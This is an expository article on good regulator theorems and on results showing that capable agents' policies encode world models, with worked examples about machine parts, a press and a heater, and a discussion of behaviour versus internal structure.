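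The posterior probabilities that the part is sound or cracked are (0.941, 0.059) after 00 and (0.5, 0.5) after a mixed reading. The first output scores 0.998 if the part is sound and 0.062 if it is cracked, and the second scores 0.707 in either case. The first output therefore averages 0.943 after 00 and 0.530 after a mixed reading, so the regulator should choose it after 00 and choose the second after a mixed reading. It cannot always do this if the two readings share a memory value.

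This proof does not use the labels of the memory values. It requires only a list long enough to give each posterior its own entry.

Two systems can have the same smallest memory that does as well as possible for every goal, yet differ in which smaller memories are best. If the regulator has only two values to store the result of the tests, it could merge the mixed readings with 00 or with 11. Neither choice is better for every goal, but both are better than merging 00 with 11, which would preserve only whether the readings disagree, and that has no bearing on cracks. Suppose the games instead concern whether one of the sensors is faulty, and the probability of a fault is 0.1 after 00, 0.2 after 11 and 0.6 after a mixed reading. The smallest memory that does as well as possible for every goal is still the number of 1s, but if the regulator has only two values, whether the readings disagree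 is now among the best things it could store. This difference between the two cases appears in the posteriors but not in the grouping by number of 1s.

For memory sizes between one value and the full set, paulom finds that no single memory of a given size is best for all goals about S. A theorem of this kind therefore cannot predict what a regulator with too little memory will keep unless it restricts the goals further.

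### Goals that share a world

One way to restrict the goals is to make them all depend only on a common set of outcomes, with fixed rules for how observations and outputs lead to outcomes. Many combinations of state and output may then lead to the same outcome, and every goal has to value those combinations equally. Games about S are the special case in which the outcome records the state and the output separately.

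In this more general setting, the conditions about achievable results and expected utility are still equivalent, with distributions over outcomes replacing the tables P(r|s). The condition about merging and randomising memory values has no simple counterpart. Two observations may be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another, so a regulator can sometimes achieve the same outcomes with memories that cannot be converted into each other by merging and randomising their values.

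Suppose a vault opens with either a key or a code. The key has one of four shapes, and the code is one of five. All twenty combinations of shape and code are equally likely, and the key jams one time in a hundred. Once the vault is open, the regulator can take any of ten prizes. It inspects the vault, stores a memory, and later learns which prize it wants.

With four memory values, the regulator should remember the shape of the key, which succeeds with probability 0.99, whereas remembering four of the codes would succeed with probability 0.8. With five values, it should remember the code, which always succeeds. The best memory of each size is the same whichever prize is the goal. The shape and the code have no information in common, so adding a fifth value completely changes what the regulator should store.

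Five values are enough here, although there are twenty kinds of vault. Two vaults with the same code but different keys require the same play whatever the prize, so these games are not rich.

Agreement can also disappear as memory grows. In a variant without codes, a second tool always opens one of each vault's ten drawers, provided that this tool also matches the vault's shape. With four memory values, every regulator should store the shape. A regulator seeking a particular prize could use a fifth value to mark one kind of vault in which the second tool always opens that prize's drawer, and regulators seeking different prizes would mark different vaults. But the fifth value raises the chance of success by only 0.00025, so even a small penalty on memory use would keep all of them at four values.

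### What most goals prefer

Many pairs of memories can't be ranked if one must be better than the other for every goal. The same post also compares memories by which is better for most goals, using methods from Turner's power-seeking theorems, which identify options that are best for many different goals. Directly counting the goals for which each memory is better does not give a consistent ranking. In an example with three observations and two outputs, paulom found three memories such that, for most goals, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

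Averaging over goals avoids this problem. Suppose some relabelling of the outcomes turns everything a regulator can achieve with M′ into something it can achieve with M. Then M does at least as well as M′ on average, for every probability distribution over goals that the relabelling leaves unchanged.

In the machine part example, one memory records whether at least one reading was 1, and another records whether both were. The first memory's value "no 1s" has probability 0.64 for a sound part and 0.04 for a cracked one, while the second's value "both 1s" has probability 0.04 for a sound part and 0.64 for a cracked one. Each memory is better for some goals, but their average value is the same under any distribution over goals that treats sound and cracked parts alike.

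In a stronger version, if the results achievable with M contain k suitably separate relabelled copies of those achievable with M′, then the probability that M is optimal and M′ is not is at least k times the probability of the reverse. The comparison leaves out goals for which both memories are optimal, and these could be the great majority.

Both results rely on goals being distributed symmetrically over outcomes. If most buyers cared far more about finding cracked parts than about confirming sound ones, the two mirror-image memories would no longer be equally good on average.

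## Recovering an environment from an agent that can pursue many goals

The posterior describes the present, such as how likely a particular part is to be cracked. To compute it, a regulator needs general knowledge, such as how often parts crack and how reliable the tests are. Another group of theorems recovers general knowledge about change, in the form of the transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), where s is the present state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. In the basic version, the agent sees the state perfectly, so it doesn't need to infer anything about the present.

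The agent in these theorems is a regulator that acts many times in a row, and the environment is the system it acts on. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved the main result, that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals reveals the environment's transition probabilities through its choices. They compare this with planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and an environment. Their theorem covers the remaining case, in which an observer derives the environment from the policy and the goals.

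As in the two-stage theorem, the agent has to be ready before it learns its goal. Its policy takes the place of the memory M, and the environment takes the place of the observation.

### Agents, goals and failure rates

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that never change. The agent must be able to get from every state to every other state, though not necessarily in one step. For example, if a factory press jams on 30% of stamps, the states include "ready" and "jammed", one of the actions is "stamp", and P(jammed|ready, stamp) = 0.3.

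A goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, such as "get the press ready and stamp, then see a jam". Each sub-goal specifies some states or actions and when they must occur, which can be now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also consist of several alternative lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest list.

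The agent chooses each action as a deterministic function of the goal and the history so far. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. With δ = 0.5, for example, an agent must succeed at least 1% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 2% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or how it learned.

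### The switching point

Richens and colleagues use the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer and alert them. If a perfect robot goes to find the engineer, that plan is at least as likely to succeed as the repair. From this choice we can rank the two unknown probabilities, but we can't determine either value. The proof therefore uses goals in which both alternatives' chances of success depend on the same unknown probability, in a way the observer can calculate.

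Suppose an observer wants to know how often the press jams. The goal offers two alternatives:

1. Ring a bell now, then get at most k jams in the next ten stamps.
2. Sound a horn now, then get more than k jams in the next ten stamps.

The first action shows which alternative the agent has chosen. Any two different actions can serve as the signal.

After each stamp the agent has to get the press ready again. It has no time limit and can reach every state from every other, so a good agent always succeeds eventually. The rest of the environment therefore doesn't affect the best possible success rates. The number of jams follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin.

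| k | Chance of at most k jams | Chance of more than k jams | Perfect agent chooses | Agent with δ = 0.5 may choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than k | more than k |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than k | more than k |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than k | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most k | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most k | at most k |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, the median number of jams. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.3. This may not be exact, because a perfect agent would switch at 3 for any jam probability between 0.259 and 0.355. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate could be 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

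Each value of k, like each ticket price in the machine-part example, shows which side of a threshold the probability is on. The observer repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. Each combination needs at most about as many goals as there are tries.

### How accurate the recovered probabilities are

Let P be the true transition probability, P̂ the estimate and n the maximum goal depth. The theorem gives

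|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

To derive this, let N be the number of tries, X the number of successful transitions among them, and k* the switching point. The agent chooses "at most k*", so

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(X > k*)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). One step earlier the agent chose "more than k* − 1", so P(X ≥ k*) has the same lower bound.

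The one-sided Chebyshev inequality states that a variable is t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²). If k* is t standard deviations above the mean, then (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is at most 1/(1 + t²), and so t² is at most 1/(1 − δ). The same argument works below the mean. Since X has mean NP and variance NP(1 − P),

|k* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

The estimate is k*/N, so dividing by N gives its error. Each try uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the state and taking the action and one for the outcome. The signal adds one more sub-goal in total, so N tries need depth n = 2N + 1. Substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

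For P = 0.5 and n = 101, which allows 50 tries, the bound is 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.1 for one with δ = 0.5. Both bounds are loose. A perfect agent switches at 25 only if the probability is between 0.490 and 0.510. With δ = 0.5 and a true probability of 0.5, the switching point lies between 23 and 27, so the error is at most 0.04.

For any failure rate δ below 1, the bound shrinks to zero as n grows. Even for an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate at depth 5,001, the bound is 0.1. When k is far from the expected number of successes, one alternative is almost certain to fail, so even this agent must choose the other to maintain its success rate.

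However, an imperfect agent may not be able to keep the same failure rate at every depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent responds only to the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, then for any δ below 1 its failure rate exceeds δ on some goal, possibly a very deep one. For these agents, the bound on the error therefore stops shrinking at some finite depth.

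Rare transitions are also hard to recover. If the press catches fire on one stamp in a thousand, the error bound for a perfect agent at n = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the probability of a fire. Such an agent could choose as if fires never happened. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or imperfect success need to learn only the more common transitions.

### Agents that look one step ahead

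The bound is infinite at n = 1, which could be because short-sighted agents need no model or because the proof is too weak to show that they do. Richens and colleagues settle this with a second theorem, which shows that even if an agent is perfect at every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step", its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

The proof uses environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so these environments are compatible with whatever the agent does. In these environments, any given transition can have any probability from 0 to 1, so no procedure can rule out any value.

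One-step choices provide some information if the observer knows that actions differ. Suppose the agent can stamp or tap, and it stamps when the goal is a jam. Stamping is then at least as likely to cause a jam as tapping, but the two probabilities could be 0.02 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98. One-step goals provide no fixed value, such as a ticket price, to compare these probabilities with. The longer goals create one from repeated tries. A single stamp after the signal is enough to show whether a jam is more likely than not.

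### Agents that fail at some goals

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes per state. Their agents first estimated the transition probabilities from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement and then planned with these estimates. The procedure used only the agents' choices.

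Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee, but the procedure still worked. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 200, then stopped improving. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.03 on average, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent rather than the procedure.

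In the experiment, the procedure still worked when the agents' competence was uneven. Because these agents were built to use a model, the experiment does not show that agents acquire one when their designers don't supply it.

Lu and colleagues handle uneven competence by dropping the requirement of success at all goals. They consider one transition at a time and require a low failure rate only for goals that test it. Their goals offer a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in N tries. A perfect agent prefers r + 1 when P is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so the thresholds are evenly spaced. For δ below 0.5, they prove that

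|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this is 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the earlier theorem. The second term does not shrink with more tries, so the earlier bound is better for very deep goals. Their procedure uses the true value of P to decide whether to certify the agent's estimate, so it can check an agent against a known environment but cannot recover an unknown one.

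### Agents that choose at random

The theorem of Richens and colleagues requires a deterministic agent. Suppose an agent chooses between the two alternatives by tossing a coin and then pursues its choice perfectly. It succeeds half the time, whatever P is. The best possible success rate is at most 1, so the agent's failure rate is always 0.5 or less, yet its choices contain no information about the press.

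Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that this is the critical value. If δ is below 0.5, the agent must favour the likelier alternative whenever the difference between the two is large enough. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must give more than half its probability to any alternative whose chance of success is above 0.625. For the press, this forces it towards "at most 3", at 0.650, but not towards "more than 2", at 0.617. The observer looks for the largest k at which the agent is still at least as likely to choose "more than k". With N tries, the error is at most

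√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and 50 tries, this gives 0.11 for a perfect agent and 0.21 for one with δ = 0.45. For deterministic agents, the figures are 0.07 and 0.10. Cifuentes's explanation is that an agent that mixes its strategies can avoid learning precisely which one is best.

### Simpler goals

The goals in the original proof are very long when written out. For ten stamps, the goal has to list all 1,024 possible sequences of jams and clean stamps. Cifuentes replaces these with goals that have only two alternatives, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. A perfect agent chooses the first when P^r is greater than (1 − P)^s.

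For the press, a single jam has probability 0.3 and three clean stamps in a row have probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so a perfect agent chooses the clean stamps. Four clean stamps in a row have probability 0.240, so the agent chooses the jam over them. These two choices place the jam probability between 0.276 and 0.318, a narrower range than ten tries gave with the original goals. The observer can narrow it further with longer runs. Two jams in a row have probability 0.09, so the agent chooses them over seven clean stamps (0.082) but not over six (0.118). The choice over seven raises the lower limit to 0.295.

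Cifuentes proves that the error from such goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n for perfect deterministic agents. The same rate holds for deterministic agents with δ below 0.5 if the goals are about three times as deep. The number of goals the procedure needs grows only linearly with n. Richens and colleagues had used similar runs in their experiments but regarded the method's error bounds as weaker. Cifuentes's result weakens the generality assumption, since the whole transition function can be recovered from an agent that can only compare runs of successes and failures.

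### When the states are hidden

Richens and colleagues listed the assumption of full observation as a limitation of their theorem, saying it was unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Cifuentes proves that his theorem for randomising agents still holds, with the same error bound, when the agent receives only noisy observations of the state, or none at all.

Suppose the agent controls the press without any sensors. It still has to choose whether to aim for at most 3 jams in ten stamps or more than 3. After signalling its choice, it can act at random. Random actions will eventually get the press ready and stamp it as many times as needed, and each stamp will jam with probability 0.3, so the agent succeeds as often as one with sensors. To choose well, it must know that the jam probability is 0.3, but it never has to know whether the press is currently jammed, and it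 can achieve the goal without finding out that it has.

The observer can therefore recover P(s′|s,a) for the hidden states, but the theorem does not recover how the observations depend on the states. A perfect agent in these games can move at random without using its observations, so it need not keep a posterior. An agent would need both sets of probabilities to track the hidden state by Bayes' rule. The two-stage theorem has the opposite limitation. It shows that a regulator must distinguish different posteriors about a state, but it does not recover how that state changes.

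Cifuentes calls his result "somewhat counterintuitive". It depends on the goals having no time limit, and he notes that a penalty for slowness could make the theorem false. It also depends on the goals referring to the true states, which the agent may not be able to see. If all states look the same and a goal refers only to observations, every policy that meets the goal's requirements on actions does equally well, so we can't learn anything about the transitions from the agent's choices.

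An optimal agent with partial observations may also not need to know every transition probability. Suppose a light comes on after every stamp and goes off at the next step, whether or not the press has jammed. If goals refer only to the light and the agent's actions, success never depends on the jam probability, so an optimal agent need not know it. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer can recover from goals about observations.

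Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reports theorems that address the question about hidden states. They turn prediction into yes-or-no bets and cover agents that randomise and have low average regret, meaning that their average performance is close to the best possible. When such an agent sees the whole state, one can approximately recover the transition probabilities from it. When it does not, it must have memory that resembles a posterior and retains the distinctions it needs for prediction. The memory result is closer to the two-stage theorem because it concerns what the agent keeps from its observations.

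### One reward instead of many goals

All of these agents can pursue any goal from a large family. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer learns about the environment from an agent that is perfect at just one thing. In an environment with n states and m actions, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits. (Here n is the number of states, not the depth of a goal.)

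The agent sees the state, always takes the same action in the same state, and has no memory. It maximises the fixed-horizon total, discounted sum, or long-run average of a non-constant reward that depends on the state. The observer begins with a uniform distribution over all possible environments or, more generally, any distribution that does not change when the actions are relabelled.

An agent of this kind has m^n possible policies, since it chooses one of m actions in each of n states. Swapping the effects of two actions in one state of an environment makes the same swap in its best policy. Swaps like this pair the environments where one policy is best with those where any other policy is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Environments with ties make up a negligible share. Learning which policy is best therefore leaves 1 in m^n of the possible environments,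 so it provides log₂(m^n) = n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to 46 bits. Fully describing the environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy provides about 1/40 of a bit per probability.

The bits specify which action is better but not how likely its effects are. Suppose the press has two states, working and broken, and two actions, and the agent earns a reward whenever the press is working. The best action in each state is the one more likely to lead to "working", so the optimal policy provides two bits, one for each state. An observer who starts from a uniform prior expects each action to lead to "working" with probability 1/2. After learning that the first action is better in some state, the observer expects that action to lead to "working" from that state with probability 2/3, and the other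 action with probability 1/3.

The amount of information is the same for every reward that satisfies the assumptions. With any other prior, the average can be lower but never higher, because the observer learns at most which of the m^n possible policies the agent follows. Harwood and colleagues leave four kinds of agent for later work: those that randomise, have memory, see only part of the state, or fall short of the optimum.

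### Agents that survive changes to the environment

In the theorems so far, the goal varies and the environment stays the same. Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in 2024 for changes to the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), they considered an agent that stays close to optimal when somebody intervenes, in any of a range of ways, on the process that produces its data. They showed that such an agent must have learned, at least approximately, what causes what in that process. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result to sequential decision problems in 2025.

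Richens and colleagues argue that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. They consider a state with two variables, one of which influences the other within a single time step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination of values, which is enough to plan for any goal, but it does not show which variable is the cause.

For example, suppose the press overheats on half of all stamps. It jams on 80% of the stamps where it overheats and on 20% of the others. These figures could arise because overheating causes jams or because jams cause overheating. An agent that never faces a change to the press can choose perfectly without knowing which is true. Installing a cooler that prevents overheating, however, would lower the jam rate to 20% if overheating causes jams, but leave it at 50% if jams cause overheating. To be ready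 for the cooler, the agent has to know whether overheating causes jams or the reverse.

In both kinds of theorem, the agent is told which goal or environment it faces, and the observer finds the model by changing what the agent is told and watching its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes this information, so the agent has only its past observations and actions to go on. Anything the agent knows about the environment must then be in its memory, as in Wentworth's set-up.

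### How much the test goals assume

Harwood and colleagues object that the goals in the theorem of Richens and colleagues feel unnatural. For example, people don't normally ask a robot for at most three jams in ten stamps. Cifuentes makes a similar point about his version with hidden states, where the agent does all its reasoning at the first step by working out which alternative is more likely. A critic could therefore say that the theorem assumes its conclusion, because the goals are really questions about probabilities.

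Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only a small set of simple goals and that many other sets of tasks would probably also work. Cifuentes's two-way goals support this, although they still require the agent to compare runs of the same event. Harwood and colleagues show how much less an observer learns from a single natural goal, such as maximising a reward. Whether a capable agent's ordinary work would reveal the transition probabilities depends on how often that work requires a choice between plans with similar chances of success.

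The goals also require the agent to commit to a choice with its first action. An agent that knows nothing about the press but learns quickly would succeed if it could stamp a hundred times before choosing, but the goals do not allow this. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must succeed without practice, not to good learners with no prior model. Richens and colleagues accept that in environments too complex to model in advance, an agent will have to learn partly as it acts.

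Under these conditions, the theorem implies that an agent with the required success has the information about its environment in its policy, however its designers trained it. This supports part of Richens and colleagues' broader conclusion that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which opposes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues also recommend that designers build an explicit model into the agent, but the theorem does not imply this, because an agent without one can carry the same information.

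The recovered probabilities may also differ from the agent's beliefs. An agent might know the jam rate exactly but plan badly, and its poor choices would then lead to a poor estimate. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent succeeds according to its own model rather than in the real environment, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. But the observer then has to assume that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to avoid.

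Richens and colleagues also say their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses this model for planning or anything else. They don't claim to show what the agent knows in any deeper sense. The proof treats the agent as a function from goals and histories to actions, so it would also apply to a table that listed the right action for every case.

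## What the theorems leave open about internal structure

A behavioural claim is about which outputs follow which inputs. For example, a list of days and settings is enough to check that "the controller heats on every cold day". A structural claim is about the parts inside a regulator and how they work together, for example "the controller estimates the chance of a cold day and then picks the setting with the highest expected comfort". The list cannot confirm this second claim, because a controller with one fixed setting for each sensor reading could produce the same list.

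The one-stage theorems, which Harwood calls behavioural, require of a regulator's internal structure only that it be compatible with the regulator's outputs. He adds in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the word "posterior" suggests a belief that the regulator updates, but that his theorem does not require the regulator to have such a belief.

### Where the memory comes from

The two-stage theorem's conclusion is about the memory M, but the theorem assumes that everything the regulator retains from X passes through M. The proof does not show that a regulator without such a variable would develop one.

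In any regulator that loses access to X before the game arrives, the complete physical state between the two events can serve as M, because it contains everything the regulator has kept from X. If somebody inspects a machine part in the morning and hears the ticket price in the afternoon, M is the whole person at noon. The argument that different posteriors need different memory values then applies to the person as a whole, but it does not identify a group of neurons or a page in a notebook as the location of the posterior. The other half of the theorem fails for this M, because the person at noon also remembers details that the posterior does not depend on, such as the order of the readings and the smell of the workshop.

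A designer can identify a smaller store, such as one register in a computer, by checking that the output depends on X only through that register. This check requires looking inside the regulator, and the theorem assumes that this condition holds.

### Twenty readings and twenty-one labels

Suppose the regulator receives 20 readings of a part, each correct with probability 0.8, and half of all parts are cracked. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings of readings. Each 1 multiplies the odds of a crack by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. After k 1s and 20 − k 0s, the odds are

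4^k / 4^(20 − k) = 16^(k − 10)

The posterior therefore depends only on k, so there are 21 possible posteriors. Storing the string takes 15.4 bits on average, while storing k takes 3.86.

Three regulators could store the same information in different forms.

| Number of 1s (k) | First regulator stores | Second regulator stores | Third regulator stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.059 | teal |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | amber |
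| 11 | 11 | 0.941 | grey |
| 12 | 12 | 0.996 | pink |

Suppose there are 20 possible ticket prices, one in each gap between neighbouring posteriors, so that the games are rich. The second regulator compares its stored probability with the price. The third looks up "buy" or "refuse" in a table with a row for each of the 21 colours and a column for each of the 20 prices, which makes 420 entries. After k 1s, the posterior lies above exactly the k lowest prices, so the first regulator buys if the price is among them, and needs neither a probability nor a table.

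All three play perfectly with 3.86 bits of memory, so they are optimal and minimal. The theorem allows all 21! (about 5 × 10¹⁹) ways to pair 21 colours with the 21 posteriors.

The theorem also leaves open how the regulator gets from the readings to the label. It could count the 1s, multiply the odds, or search a list of all 1,048,576 strings that its designer prepared in advance. H(M) measures only the storage of the result, not the calculation or the list. Wentworth made a similar point in the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, where he said that an optimal strategy can "encrypt everything on the way in" and decrypt it on the way out, with only noise in between.

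The three regulators behave differently when a new price appears. Suppose the old prices included 0.6 and 0.97, and the new one is 0.7. After eleven 1s, the second regulator compares 0.7 with 0.941 and buys. The third has no column for 0.7. The first can determine that 0.7 lies between two old prices, but this does not settle whether to buy. The wiki page *Behavior versus structure* gives such cases as the reason for caring about structure. Good behaviour on some inputs does not imply good behaviour on others, whereas the right structure does.

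Even perfect play at every possible price would not show that the regulator calculates probabilities, however. The first regulator could convert the price c into a number of 1s and buy when

k > 10 + log₁₆(c/(1 − c))

At a price of 0.7, the right-hand side is 10.3, so the regulator buys after eleven or more 1s. It chooses correctly at every price without computing the probability of a crack.

### A memory that must be ready after every reading

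Stricter demands on the regulator give a stronger result. Suppose the readings arrive one at a time, the regulator sees each of them once, and the price may arrive after any of them. The two-stage theorem then applies separately at every point. Let Mₜ be the memory after t readings and pₜ the posterior at that point. If the games are rich at every point, and the memory is always as small as perfect play allows, the memory values and the possible posteriors correspond one to one. Call this correspondence ψₜ:

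pₜ = ψₜ(Mₜ)

If the readings are independent given the state of the part, a regulator can meet this demand at every step by updating its posterior one reading at a time.

Let U be the regulator's rule for turning its old memory and a new reading x into its next memory, and let B be Bayes' rule, which turns the old posterior and x into the next posterior. The two rules describe the same step, so

ψₜ₊₁(U(m, x)) = B(ψₜ(m), x)

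Because the correspondence is one-to-one, we can solve this for U:

U(m, x) = ψₜ₊₁⁻¹(B(ψₜ(m), x))

The regulator's update rule must give the same result as translating its memory into a posterior, applying Bayes' rule and translating the new posterior back into a memory state.

The update rule may not look like Bayes' rule. After a reading of 1, Bayes' rule changes the crack probability p to 0.8p/(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), so two such readings take it from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.941. A token on a row of squares can make the same transitions without any multiplication by moving one square right for every 1 and one square left for every 0. When it is d squares to the right of its starting point, the odds of a crack are 4^d. The same token would work for the workshop whose tests have accuracy 0.75, where the odds are 3^d, because the memory only groups observations and the update rule adds only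 how one group leads to another.

Part of this result holds even if the price always arrives after the twentieth reading. If the regulator merged two different posteriors after the tenth reading, the same ten later readings would lead to two different final posteriors, and the regulator could not tell which was correct. So it has to keep different posteriors apart at every step. But if only the final memory has a cost, the regulator could store the first 19 readings in full and count the 1s at the end. A cost on memory at every step rules this out.

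Readiness matters more when the system changes. If a mechanic replaces the part with a random new one after the tenth reading, the first ten readings are useless for a bet after the twentieth. A regulator therefore needs them only if it might face a bet before the replacement.

When the system changes gradually, the update rule must also include its dynamics. Suppose a sound part cracks with probability 0.01 between one reading and the next. Before using the new reading, the regulator must raise p to p + 0.01(1 − p). The crack probability is 0.503 after a 1 followed by a 0, but 0.512 after a 0 followed by a 1. Because the order of the readings affects the posterior, the token on its row of squares is no longer enough, and the minimal memory must also reflect that order.

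Virgo and colleagues require a similar match between a system's changes of state and the beliefs an observer attributes to it. But the observer chooses how to interpret the system, so even a doorstop counts as having a model, with beliefs that never change.

### Separate variables, working parts and planning

A memory that follows a Bayesian update rule need not have separate variables. Suppose the regulator takes two readings of each of two unrelated parts, A and B. Each part has three possible posteriors, so there are nine combinations, and the minimal memory takes 3.17 bits. An engineer would probably build one slot for A and another for B. The theorem also allows a regulator that numbers the nine combinations in a random order and stores that number, in which case no slot in its memory is about A alone.

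Nayebi derives similar results for agents that only play well on average, and they have the same limit. Suppose an event has probability 0.941 after one history and 0.059 after another, and the agent has to bet for or against it. If its memory is the same after both histories, it bets for the event with the same probability q. Its success rate falls short of the best possible rate by a fraction 0.94(1 − q) after the first history and 0.94q after the second, which averages 0.47 for any q. If a test consisted only of such pairs, an agent with an average shortfall of 1% could therefore have the same memory after both histories in only about 2% of them.

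From this Nayebi derives what he calls informational modularity. If the tests come in blocks, such as bets about part A and bets about part B, an agent with a low enough shortfall must give different memory values to histories that call for opposite confident bets in any block. The theorem only restricts which histories may share a memory value. It doesn't require separate components, and the random numbering of nine combinations satisfies it. Nayebi also proves that if two agents' shortfalls both approach zero on the same tests, and neither memory makes unnecessary distinctions, then each memory can be translated into the other. The two memories can still be laid out differently, with two slots in one agent and a single scrambled number in the other.

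A regulator can also contain a correct posterior that has no effect on what it does. Suppose the regulator that stores k also has a dial that shows the probability of a crack, and nothing in the regulator responds to the dial. The dial's position is a function of k, so it adds nothing to H(M), and the regulator is still minimal. Turning the dial by hand would not change any purchase. In another regulator with the same memory entropy and the same purchases, the dial might control the purchases. Only interfering with the dial would reveal the difference.

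The theorems do not require planning either. The rule P(r|m, y) can compare the expected value of buying with that of refusing, or it can read the answer from the table of 420 entries. Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem about agents with many goals gives strong theoretical support to theories in psychology and neuroscience that assume agents have world models, such as active inference. But those theories also make claims about how perception and prediction produce an agent's choices. The theorem does not bear on those claims, because it holds for tables as well as planners.

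### The internal model principle

When a critic complained that the good regulator theorems ignore time, Harwood pointed him to a theorem from linear control theory that does constrain the form of a controller.

Suppose a heater has to keep a room at a target temperature while the room loses heat at a constant but unknown rate. Let e be the room's temperature minus the target, u the heater's output and d the effect of the heat loss, and suppose that every minute

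new e = 0.5e + u + d

Let d be −3. If the controller responds only to the current error, with u = −e, the temperature settles where e = 0.5e − e − 3, so e = −2. The room stays two degrees too cold because this controller produces heat only when there is an error. A controller that holds e at zero must keep producing u = 3 with no error as input. To do this for any rate of heat loss, it must be able to hold any constant output with no error as input.

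A running total w of past errors makes this possible. Every minute, the controller adds the current error e to w, and the heater's output is u = −e − 0.5w. The total stops changing only when e = 0, which happens at w = −6 and u = 3. If the heater weakens to 90% of its strength, w settles at −6.67 and the error is still zero. A controller that always produced 3 would then leave the room 0.6 degrees too cold.

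When there is no error, the running total follows the rule "new w = w", which is a copy of the rule for the heat loss, "new d = d". If the heat loss rose and fell like a sine wave, the controller would need an internal oscillator of the same frequency. More generally, by the internal model principle of Francis and Wonham, a controller that completely and robustly removes the effect of a class of signals must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate them.

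Ruffini (2025) sets out the theorem's assumptions in *The Algorithmic Regulator*. The controlled system and the source of the signals must both be linear, with finitely many variables and laws that do not change over time. The error must go to zero in the long run, even when the system differs somewhat from the design (robustness). For nonlinear systems, there is generally no equally complete version of the theorem without further assumptions about their structure.

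Within those limits, the conclusion constrains the controller's own equations, which the two-stage theorem leaves open. The scrambled labels of the third regulator have no counterpart here, since a linear controller cannot encode the required dynamics arbitrarily. An engineer can still choose different internal variables, so that the running total is a combination of several of them. The controller copies only the behaviour of the disturbance, not of the room, and in the heating example the copy represents only the fact that the heat loss stays the same.

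### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In the comments on his 2021 post about the good regulator theorem, Wentworth called the work a side project. He was already studying when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure as well as its black-box function, a question he found much more promising.

Later that year he set out a research programme in *Selection Theorems*. A selection theorem derives properties of the agents that a selection process, such as evolution or neural network training, tends to produce across a broad class of environments. The programme's aim is to work out what kind of thing a goal is, which data structures can represent goals and world models, and how these connect. A companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, includes the two-stage theorem.

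In the AXRP interview, Wentworth illustrated the problem with the bacterium E. coli, which swims towards sugar. Its measurements are very noisy, so it tracks the trend in sugar concentration. Certain molecules on its surface carry many phosphate groups while the concentration is rising, and the number returns to a baseline when the concentration is steady. Biologists describe the bacterium as keeping an internal model and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical quantities. Wentworth said that nobody has a good way to get from such equations to goals and world models.

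Because optimal systems can encrypt everything, he expects the missing structure to come from two other pressures, breadth and robustness. A design is broad if many slightly different versions of it also work, and robust if it still works when its data change a little.

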